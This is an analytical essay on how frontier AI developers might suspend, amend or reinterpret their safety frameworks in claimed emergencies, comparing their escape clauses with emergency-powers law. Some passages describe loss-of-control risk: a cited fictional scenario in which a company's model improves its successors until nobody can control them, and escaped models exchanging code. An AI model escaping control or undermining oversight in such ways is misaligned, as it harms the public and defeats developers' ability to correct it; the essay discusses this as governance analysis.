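# How AI developers might suspend their own safety commitments under claimed emergencies

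## What do AI developers promise, and what would it mean to suspend the promise?

Frontier developers are companies that train some of the most capable AI models of the day. Many publish a safety framework, a policy on how the company will assess severe risks from its models and which safeguards it will apply before training or releasing them. These risks include help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework.

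METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic issued the first one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write their own, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve published frameworks. Nine include conditions for halting a planned release, and eight include conditions for halting development. In a crisis, these promises to halt are likely to be the hardest to keep.

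### How an if-then commitment works

Most frameworks use if-then commitments. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguard Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until it is. Part of the appeal is political, because people who expect dangerous capabilities within months can agree on the same rule as people who doubt they will ever arrive. The second group expects the rule to require little beyond some testing.

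For example, a model that could stand in for an expert adviser might enable more people to build biological weapons. The Carnegie primer sets the tripwire at the point where a malicious user, with the model's advice, would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Once a model crosses it, the developer may release the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract that advice. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who holds the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. A developer that cannot do both should not release or keep the model.

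Anthropic's current rule has the same structure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets the threshold at a model that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. The matching safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), include classifiers (automated filters that block dangerous requests and answers), payments to outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security controls. Anthropic activated these safeguards in May 2025, according to its announcement of version 3.0 of the policy (Anthropic, 2026).

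It is hard to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold that triggers a promised safeguard. The decisive experiment would be to give novices a laboratory and a model and see whether they produced a weapon. Nobody can responsibly run that experiment, so developers rely on easier substitutes. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests does not show that the risk is high, and a longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. The company applied the safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI did the same with a coding model in February 2026. *GPT-5.3-Codex*, its safety report on that model, says that OpenAI is treating the model as "High" capability in cybersecurity although it lacks definitive evidence. A developer under pressure could instead decide, given the same uncertainty, that its model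 had not crossed the threshold, and it would then not need an exception to its commitments.

### Four ways a promise can stop binding

A developer suspends a commitment when it sets the commitment aside temporarily without withdrawing it. Commitments can also stop constraining developers in less orderly ways, and the results may look similar to outsiders.

A developer may use an escape clause, a passage in its safety framework on when the framework's requirements may be lowered. An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that the clause allowed Anthropic to consider lowering its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones and its own addition to the risk would be small. No confirmed use of such a clause is known.

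A developer may instead amend the text of its promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place. Version 3.0, of February 2026, removed the unilateral commitment to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic kept its biological-weapons safeguards as a plan it will follow whatever others do, but turned the more demanding standards into recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for, so it changed its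 standing rule in advance. It set no date for the old rule to return.

Whether that broke a promise is disputed. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it did. Anthropic replies that the policy was always a living document, and that a single company might find the safeguards for its highest risk levels impossible to achieve. Both positions can be right, because Anthropic published its reasons and reserved the right to revise the policy, but anyone who had relied on the pledge to pause no longer had it.

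Developers can also amend their commitments during an incident. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework after its Astra model came close to the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. The company's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, which gives some idea of how much compute a developer could save by dropping a safeguard. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had met the threshold and so required stronger safeguards. OpenAI therefore applied its if-then rule at about the time it was rewriting the document that contains it.

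A developer can change what a commitment requires by reinterpreting it, without changing the wording. OpenAI's framework calls for special protections against deception and sabotage by models with high cybersecurity risk. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these protections. OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework, though it also called the wording "ambiguous". On OpenAI's reading, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the protections apply only when a model also shows long-range autonomy, which OpenAI says it has no robust way to measure. The protections will therefore seldom take effect.

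Finally, a developer may simply fail to do what it promised. Anthropic (2026) admits on its page of RSP updates that, in the policy's first year, it finished a round of model evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It judged the risk minimal, and the next version of the policy extended the interval to six months. A more serious but unproven allegation concerns OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported in July that some experts doubted whether the company had properly put in place its safeguards against misbehaving models in large-scale internal use.

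Of the four, only using an escape clause is strictly a suspension, because the rule remains and already provides for the exception. An amendment replaces the rule. A developer that ignored a safeguard during a crisis and quietly resumed it later would have suspended it in practice without admitting it.

Outsiders can see some of these events more easily than others. Amendments are the easiest to detect, since anyone can compare the new text with the old, though even a public change can still go unnoticed. Anthropic commits to publishing each version by the day it takes effect and to logging the differences, but other companies explain less. Stelling and colleagues compared successive frameworks from two developers and found weaker commitments without clear justification. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had changed "would" to "may" in several places, and Google DeepMind had added a provision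 for weighing its models' risks against those of competitors. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported on another outside review, which found that leading companies had "quietly backed away" from some protocols.

Outsiders will not know that a company has used an escape clause unless the company discloses it. In the Codex case, OpenAI did publish its narrow reading, but on page 29 of a safety report whose introduction referred to activating the associated safeguards. An outright breach usually comes to light only through a confession, a whistleblower or an audit. Anthropic promises to report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described, including temporary ones, but generally in its next Risk Report. These reports come out every three to six months, so a short emergency could begin and end between two of them.

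### The idea of emergency powers

Constitutional lawyers have long dealt with a related problem. A war, an uprising or an epidemic can make some of the rules written for ordinary times dangerous to follow. The usual answer is emergency powers, which the law grants only for a crisis. In this pattern, a government claims a crisis, makes a temporary exception to a rule, and then returns to the rule.

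The European Convention on Human Rights, for example, lets a state derogate from some of its obligations, meaning depart from them lawfully and openly, during war or another public emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The state must inform the Council of Europe of its measures and its reasons, and it may go no further than the situation strictly requires. Some obligations, such as the ban on torture, allow no derogation. The word "claimed" matters in any such scheme because the official who declares the emergency often gains power from it.

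In AI, the rule is the safeguard and the exception is a period without it. Suppose a developer announced that it would switch off its biological-weapons filters for ninety days, for a stated reason, and then switched them back on. This would have all the elements of a suspension. But restoring the filters would not fully undo its effects, because the developer could not take back advice that users had obtained in the meantime. Relaxing the security around model weights would be even harder to reverse, because a thief who copied the weights during that period would keep them and could later remove the model's refusals.

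A developer or a government might invoke an emergency to justify suspending a safety framework. A developer might point to a reckless rival about to release a more dangerous system, or to a cyberattack that only its own unreleased model could help stop. A government might cite a war or a competitor state's progress, and press the company to remove safeguards for official use or to continue training when the framework calls for a pause.

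Appeals to competition already influence developers' safety decisions. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an Anthropic executive's remark that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But competition is an awkward basis for claiming an emergency, because it is the normal state of the industry. Unlike an attack, which usually ends, competition may continue indefinitely, so an exception that lasts as long as it does may never lapse.

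### Where the comparison is weak

Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk-management initiatives in the industry remained voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. A developer that ignored its framework in a crisis might now be breaking the law, but it might avoid this by amending the framework first, since developers write the frameworks they must follow.

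A literature search found no study that applies emergency-powers scholarship directly to safety frameworks. The parallels are therefore inferences, and they are limited by differences between companies and states.

A government declares an emergency to gain powers it lacks in normal times, whereas an AI company that suspends its safety framework regains a freedom it had before adopting it. The company can already train and release models, within the general law, and the framework is a limit it placed on itself.

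Companies also lack a separate legislature and court. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the RSP, propose changes to it. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects members of the board. The same officer also interprets the policy's text. At OpenAI, according to Stelling and colleagues, the leadership makes the final decisions, including whether to accept remaining risk, and the board may reverse them. These checks have some value, but they all operate within the company, and the people whom a failure would harm have no vote on who sits on the board.

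A company is in one respect easier to restrain than a state, because it is subject to a government whose regulators and courts it does not control. But that government may also declare the emergency.

The biggest weakness in the analogy is probably that developers can amend their policies so easily. A government usually cannot repeal a constitutional rule within days, so it has a reason to use the emergency procedure and accept the notice and limits that come with it. A board that can rewrite the rule by a vote has much less reason to declare an emergency. Anthropic put five versions of the RSP into effect between February and July 2026. Most of the changes after version 3.0 were small, and one gave the LTBT the power to request outside review of Risk Reports. But a company that revises its policy every month or so would hardly need an emergency procedure to change it in a crisis.

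## What escape clauses have developers written into their own policies?

Several developers have written exceptions into their safety policies, even though they can easily amend those policies. The idea dates from 2023, when METR first proposed safety frameworks. METR recognized that careful developers could slow down while careless ones kept going, which might leave the world no safer or even less safe. It suggested that developers guard against this by writing some flexibility into their policies.

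### METR's clause of 2023

Holden Karnofsky quotes METR's proposal at length in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He helped METR develop the idea of safety frameworks, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on the third version of its RSP.

Under METR's clause, a developer could continue scaling, which means training ever more capable models, after its own policy called for a halt. It would first have to believe that the risks from other developers' scaling were unacceptably high and exhaust the other ways of preventing those risks, including intensive advocacy for regulation. Even then, the clause applied only in "some scenarios", which METR did not list. While it continued scaling, the developer would have to keep working with governments on immediate limits that would bind every developer, itself included.

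METR also wanted the developer to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe. The developer would have to describe the catastrophic risks as immediate and name its own systems among the causes. Few companies would want to put that in writing, and the embarrassment was probably the main restraint in the design, since the passage names nobody who must approve the decision and sets no end date. METR did not include the general public among those to be told, although a company could hardly keep the notice quiet once its whole staff had read it.

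Karnofsky now thinks the wording was too strong. It was based on the assumption that tests would show the world fairly clearly when models had become dangerous, which he says overestimated the tests. His example is Anthropic's biological-weapons safeguards. More than nine months after activating them as a precaution, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He uses the term "grey zone" for the stage at which a developer can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high, and expects to be in it for a long time.

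A developer in the grey zone could not honestly use METR's clause, because it would have to announce an immediate catastrophic danger that it could not demonstrate. It would therefore have to pause or rewrite its policy. Karnofsky would tone down the language about unacceptable and immediate risk but keep the permission to continue scaling, since he does not think responsible developers should slow down when others will not. However, his revision would let a developer continue without making the admission that discourages use of METR's clause.

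### Anthropic's clauses from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's first RSP, of September 2023, contained a narrower exception, under which the company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a "clearly bad actor" scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent unless it was stopped, where AI would help with the defence. Anthropic said it would act only "in consultation with governmental authorities". *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a 2025 survey by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, traces the exception's history.

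Of all the clauses developers have published, this one is probably the closest to emergency powers as constitutional lawyers understand them. It required a specific threat, a reason to think that relaxing the rule would help avert it, and the involvement of somebody outside the company before the exception began. However, Anthropic had to consult the officials but did not need their consent, so it could have gone ahead over their objections.

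Version 2.0, of October 2024, replaced this with a much broader clause. Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer, without equivalent protections, had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds. It argued that it would then add little to the risk, and it promised to press for US regulation that would bring the total risk down to an acceptable level. The clause stayed in the policy through version 2.2, of May 2025.

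Suppose a rival had released a weakly filtered model that could help novices make biological weapons. Under the 2023 text, Anthropic could have cited this as a reason to weaken its own filters only if a global catastrophe was imminent and its own AI would help to prevent it. Under the 2024 text, it could have considered weakening them simply because the rival's model was available, even if the rival was not malicious and weaker filters would protect nobody. Anthropic also replaced its 2023 promise to consult government officials before acting with a promise to lobby them for rules that would cover everybody.

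### What version 3.4 requires

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* removed the company's unilateral commitment to pause, and with it much of the need for an exception. Version 3.4 (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. It contains no passage like the 2023 emergency clause, but several of its provisions have a similar effect.

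The most formal escape clause concerns marginal-risk arguments. Anthropic must explain whether the benefits of its systems justify the risks in each Risk Report, a periodic assessment of its models' dangers. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). If a marginal-risk argument plays "a major role" in a decision to proceed, the board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the report.

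Anthropic also has to explain itself more fully in some of these cases. If it concludes that AI systems such as its own are imposing a high level of risk across the industry, and it relies even partly on a marginal-risk argument to proceed, the report must cover four further subjects:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors
- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk
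- what benefits it sees in keeping its models available or developing stronger ones
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The LTBT's veto is a substantial check by the standards of these policies. Its weakness is that the policy does not say who decides whether an argument plays a major or a lesser role. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls on interpretation, and is also one of the two people who could approve the report without the LTBT if the role were judged "lesser". The rule therefore seems to be applied partly by an official whose discretion it is meant to limit.

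The policy is also loose about when approval must happen. The board and the LTBT approve Risk Reports, but Anthropic does not publish one with each new model. When it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks, and the approval rule does not mention these analyses. Read literally, the rule would let Anthropic release a model in September based on a marginal-risk argument and not seek the LTBT's approval until a report in December. Anthropic may well apply the rule more strictly, but the text does not require it to.

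### Temporary departures under version 3.4

Another passage covers safeguards that Anthropic has described in a Risk Report and then stops applying. Anthropic promises to report noteworthy departures later and says it should try hard to keep any "ongoing (as opposed to temporary)" change from significantly increasing the risk.

The bracketed words exempt temporary changes, such as suspensions, from the one sentence that limits how much risk a change may add. The policy does not define "temporary", set a maximum length or name anyone who must approve a deviation. If Anthropic turned off its biological-weapons filters for ninety days, this passage would require it to report this afterwards and discuss the effect on overall risk. Emergency law usually limits temporary departures. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, for instance, a state must keep them within what the situation strictly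 requires.

The wording may be meant to cover routine interruptions. Software fails, engineers take systems down for repairs, and a company could not operate if its board had to approve every interruption. Anthropic also promises elsewhere in the policy to maintain protections against biological and chemical weapons that are at least as robust as its current ones, which would be hard to reconcile with a long, deliberate suspension. But because that promise is about measures "over time", a short suspension might not break it, and the passage on deviations does not distinguish an hour-long accident from a deliberate suspension lasting months.

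If Risk Reports appear six months apart, the public might not learn of a deviation until about seven months after it began. Since July, each report has covered the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so a deviation that began just after that date could go unmentioned until the next report. Anthropic may include more recent events, but it does not guarantee that its account of them will be complete.

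Even then, Anthropic may redact the public version of a report. Its listed reasons include national security restrictions and contractual obligations, which could matter if a government had asked for the suspension. Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees receive the final report without redactions.

Amending the policy is in one respect easier than relying on a marginal-risk argument within it. The LTBT must approve any Risk Report in which that argument plays a major role, but the board only has to consult the LTBT before changing the policy. If the LTBT seemed likely to refuse approval, the published rules would allow the board to remove the approval requirement first and publish the new text on the day it took effect. The board would be taking a risk, because the LTBT could still elect board members.

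### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic has also reversed the logic of its old exception. An appendix to version 3.4 describes two situations in which it will delay development and deployment if necessary. In the first, Anthropic has developed a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and will delay until it can.

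Under the 2024 clause, Anthropic needed a reason to lower its safeguards, so they stayed in place if it knew little about its rivals. The appendix requires Anthropic to delay only if it has evidence about its rivals, so it can proceed without that evidence. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will lack the information to determine whether one of these situations applies and will have to use its best judgement.

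Much also depends on the term "highly capable", which Anthropic applies to a model that crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. The threshold is reached either when models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or when AI progress runs at double its earlier pace, plausibly in large part because of automated research. If the resources behind a model, counting both computing power and more efficient methods, would normally grow 9-fold in a year, double the pace would mean two 9-fold increases in that time, or 81-fold growth. Anthropic has revised the definition twice since February, in versions 3.1 and 3.4, and says that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

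METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July, but agrees that the catastrophic risks from them were low. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from figures in the unredacted report, just short of the required doubling. According to Zinner, Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus on November 10 that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

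Meeting the threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to delay anything, because the appendix also requires evidence about competitors. Anthropic said in the prospectus that it was still evaluating the implications. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that at the end of the month the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, which is more than the appendix appears to require. Anthropic needed no exception for this. Since version 3.1 it has stated explicitly that it may pause even where no commitment requires it to.

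### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, had no escape clause, but the company added one in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had actually changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a "more protective" level.

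OpenAI's clause is in some ways tighter than the one Anthropic had at the time. It is triggered by a release, which outsiders can usually observe, whereas Anthropic could also have acted on a belief that a rival was about to pass a threshold. OpenAI also says it would publicly acknowledge the change before making it, so it could not suspend a safeguard in secret without breaking that promise.

The last condition offers less protection than it may seem to. Williams and colleagues quote the framework's fuller wording, in which "more protective" means more protective than the other developer. If that developer had almost no safeguards, OpenAI could cut its own a long way and still meet the condition. The main remaining limit would then be the requirement that overall risk must not rise meaningfully, which OpenAI assesses itself. OpenAI promises to share information to support its claim that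 its safeguards remain stronger, but Williams and colleagues found no framework in which a company explained how it would measure a rival's capabilities or safeguards.

The announcement does not give the clause its own approval process. Under the general procedure, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, reviews whether safeguards are sufficient and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership decides. None of the four conditions sets an end date or requires OpenAI to restore the old safeguard if the rival improves. OpenAI is committed to reassessing safeguards when new evidence emerges, and a rival's improvement should count as such evidence, but someone at OpenAI would still have to look for it.

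It is less clear whether the clause survives, because OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework in August 2026 and may have changed the clause. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets its legal obligations under California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI says there that it will continue to use and develop the Preparedness Framework, so the newer document does not replace the older one or repeal its exception.

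The newer document's sections on assessing and mitigating risk contain no competitor clause. OpenAI states in them that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures sufficiently reduce that risk. California requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes under the law, which for OpenAI is the Frontier Governance Framework. So if OpenAI lowered a safeguard under the Preparedness Framework because a rival had none, it would presumably still have to show that the remaining risk was acceptable under the newer document. But OpenAI decides what counts as acceptable, so the two documents might not conflict in practice.

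### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Google DeepMind has moved both toward and away from a competitor clause. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in 2024, had none. The second, from February 2025, said the company's use of the framework's protocols could depend on whether other organisations "across the field" adopted similar ones. This was broader than anything OpenAI or Anthropic had written, because it could have made the protocols themselves conditional on what other companies did, without requiring a particular dangerous model or rival.

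Google DeepMind removed that sentence in September 2025. It kept a narrower provision that lets it adjust security for a model whose capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security. The reasoning is clearest when another developer has published its model's weights, since a thief gains little by stealing a model similar to one anyone can download. Developers cannot recall weights that people have already copied, so an adjustment made for this reason would probably be permanent.

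Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in February 2025, and all three measure a model's risk against what is already possible without it. Meta treats a model as critical only if a threat scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Microsoft considers how much a model adds to what people can already do with other tools, including open-weight models. Amazon asks whether a model gives material help beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools", which may or may not include competitors' models.

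A baseline of this kind can lower a company's obligations without anyone invoking an exception. Suppose that Meta had a model that made a certain attack possible, and a rival then released another that was just as useful to the attacker. The attack would no longer depend on Meta's model, so that model might no longer count as critical, and there would be no suspended safeguard to restore. Williams and colleagues say that it is unclear how Meta applies its test in practice, so this is only a possible consequence of the wording.

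Developers can avoid the problem by measuring against a fixed date. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for judging how much a model helps a novice create known biological or chemical threats, so a rival's release in 2026 does not change the baseline.

Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 and found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Companies revise these documents often, so the October 2025 wording given here for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon may differ from later versions.

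### Has any developer invoked one?

There appears to be no confirmed case of a developer using one of these clauses. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI has not used its clause, because it promised to publicly acknowledge any use. It is much weaker evidence about companies that build a comparison with other developers into their thresholds, because they could lower a requirement without leaving any sign of it.

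Anthropic probably did not need to use its marginal-risk procedure in its August 2026 Risk Report, because the procedure requires extra explanations only when the industry-wide risk is high. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low in February.

In October 2024, looking back on its first year under the RSP, Anthropic disclosed four failures to follow the policy. It had finished evaluations three days late, changed some test tasks without updating the policy, left basic techniques out of some tests, and failed to design one set of tests around the safety margin that the policy mentioned. It judged that all four posed minimal risk. The 2023 emergency clause was in force throughout but would not have covered any of them. Anthropic changed or clarified the policy's text in response to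 three of the four, and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility.

The August 2026 report disclosed a far larger lapse. According to Constantin, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors talk with its models and rate the answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. A software setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious traffic. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even relatively unsophisticated attackers.

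Anthropic later used one of its models to search everything people had typed on the platforms in that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the remaining 440 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards.

Nobody invoked a clause here, and nothing suggests that anyone at Anthropic decided to suspend the filters, but the episode shows how a rule that relies on later reporting can fail. A company can report a deviation only after noticing it, and here the fault that disabled the safeguard also disabled the records that would have revealed the problem. The public learned of the gap about four months after it ended and fifteen months after it began. If Anthropic were to knowingly suspend the filters for eleven months under version 3.4, its Risk Reports should reveal this within about seven months of the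 start, before the suspension ended.

The table compares the three companies' clauses, using version 3.4 of the RSP for Anthropic, the April 2025 wording for OpenAI and the September 2025 wording for Google DeepMind. For Google DeepMind, "none recorded" means that Williams and colleagues report no such rule. The last two rows, which matter most for the comparison with emergency powers, are nearly empty.

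| | Anthropic: marginal-risk argument | Anthropic: temporary deviation | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The argument plays a major role in a decision to move forward | None specified | Another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Capabilities not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security |
| Who declares it | Not specified; the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy | Not specified | Not specified | None recorded |
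| Who approves it | The board and the LTBT | Not specified | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | None recorded |
| Public notice | In the Risk Report, which may have redactions | Generally in a later Risk Report, if noteworthy | Public acknowledgement before the change | None recorded |
| Expiry date | None | None | None | None recorded |
| Duty to restore the safeguard | None | None specific, but a general promise to maintain biological and chemical protections over time | None specific, but a general commitment to reassess safeguards on new evidence | None recorded |

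## When, if ever, would suspending a safeguard be justified?

An escape clause is easiest to defend if keeping a safeguard could sometimes do more harm than dropping it. Few people would rule this out completely. In 1861 Abraham Lincoln let his army commander suspend habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention, although most people at the time thought only Congress could do so. He asked whether "all the laws but one" should go unenforced so that nobody violated that one. *Chaos and Rules*, law professor Oren Gross's 2003 article on emergency powers after the September 11 attacks, begins from Lincoln's question. It also cites the philosopher Charles Fried, who argued that rights can be absolute within their scope but thought it "fanatical" to insist on this when killing one innocent person might save a nation.

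### The case for suspension

Suppose attackers are shutting down hospitals and power companies one after another by exploiting an unknown flaw in their software. A developer has an unreleased model that could find the flaw and help repair it. But the model has crossed a cybersecurity threshold in the developer's safety framework, and engineers need two more months to finish the safeguards. If the developer keeps its promise to wait for them, people may die in the meantime.

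The case for suspension is probably strongest when using the model would directly reduce the harm. Even then, the developer could give a few defenders access to the model for a few days without offering it to the public. If its framework already allows that, it does not need to suspend a safeguard.

The case of a reckless rival is harder. Suppose another company is weeks away from losing control of a dangerous system. A careful developer might use its own unfinished model for defence, the situation Anthropic described in its 2023 emergency clause. Or it might drop its safeguards to stay ahead, hoping that the world is safer with a careful company in the lead. This hope is part of Anthropic's argument against pausing on its own. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's warning that "responsible developers would lose their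 ability to do safety research".

However, staying ahead protects people only if the rival is more dangerous, the lead limits what the rival can do, and the careful developer's own model is safe enough without the safeguard. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a fictional scenario in which a company's model speeds up its AI research about tenfold. Tests show that the model has dangerous capabilities, and the company does not know whether its safeguards are sufficient. It uses the model internally anyway because it fears that an incautious competitor would otherwise build a similar system and overtake it. The model then improves its successors until nobody can control them.

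The scenario is presented only as plausible and is not evidence that this will happen, but in it the company acts on a fear about a competitor and causes the catastrophe itself. A developer with good evidence of an attack in progress has a much stronger case for suspending a safeguard than one that is guessing what a rival might do.

### What a developer would need to know about its rival

The marginal-risk argument is more modest because a developer need only show that dropping a safeguard would add very little harm, not that it would prevent any. Williams and colleagues accept that this has some intuitive appeal, since a company may reasonably ask why it should pay for protections that do not make the world appreciably safer. They also think it sensible in general to measure how much risk a model adds. But they object to using a competitor's model as the baseline, which they say is unusual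 in other industries. An airline, for example, would struggle to persuade its regulator to let it relax safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

Perhaps the closest precedent for justifying a suspension is in research on dangerous viruses. If several laboratories already work with a virus, people sometimes argue that one more adds relatively little risk. But those laboratories work under strict regulation, and AI developers mostly do not.

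A developer would need to establish that the rival's model is as capable as its own to use the argument honestly. Establishing what a model can do is difficult even for the company that built it, as Anthropic's biological-weapons tests showed. For a rival's model, the developer may have only research papers, press releases and the safety reports published with new models. These can omit information, exaggerate, or rely on tests that are not comparable. If the developer believes an exaggerated claim, it will lower its safeguards in response to a danger that does not exist.

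Companies can reduce this uncertainty by testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a 2025 pilot. A developer can also test a rival's model directly if the rival has published the weights. But a rival reckless enough to create an emergency may be the least likely to let anyone test an unreleased system.

The developer would also need to know that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Companies keep some protections secret for security or commercial reasons, and outsiders cannot learn everything a company did before release from the model's behavior. Two companies may also get equally good results with different methods, such as removing dangerous material from the training data or training the model to refuse. A developer that looked only for its own method would wrongly conclude that the other company had done nothing. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack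 rigorous ways of judging how well their own safeguards work, so they are unlikely to judge a rival's reliably.

### Why the total risk can still rise

Even a developer that knew all this would have to show that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. The frameworks do not define a meaningful increase, so the developer would need to define it and say which safeguards it could reduce and by how much.

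Consider a terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon when a rival's model already offers it. For a second unprotected model to add nothing, Williams and colleagues say, at least three conditions would have to hold:

- **The terrorist knows about the rival's model.** They call this questionable, because many people use whichever model is best known and may never learn that a lesser-known one is more dangerous.
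- **The terrorist can easily switch to it.** They think this is usually true but not always. Moving from a model that a company runs online to one that users must run themselves can take money and technical skill.
- **The two models are no more useful together than apart.** They call this unlikely, because models have different strengths. One model might be better at planning an attack, for example, and the other at solving the technical problems.

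Harm from accidents depends heavily on the number of users. Suppose a company with 10 million users removes a protection against giving dangerous medical advice, and a company with 200 million users then does the same. Even if the second company's model is no worse than the first's, the number of people exposed rises from 10 million to 210 million. Safety frameworks mostly deal with larger catastrophes than bad medical advice, so this example matters less for them than the example of the terrorist.

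More importantly, the risk of losing control of a model also grows with each poorly protected model. If one carries a 1% chance of loss of control, two carry about 2% between them, assuming the chances are independent. Williams and colleagues warn that the true figure could be higher, because escaped models might exchange code or make each other's behaviour worse. A rival's recklessness is therefore a particularly weak reason to relax safeguards against loss of control. The marginal-risk argument is much stronger when the danger is a single piece of information that anyone can already get from a free and well-known model.

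### How standards can fall

Williams and colleagues argue that competitor comparisons could erode safety standards even if every company made them perfectly. The decline might be sudden. If several developers have reserved the right to match a less careful rival, then once one company drops a safeguard, all the others are free to follow, and those that hesitate may lose business. Standards across the industry then fall to those of the least responsible company.

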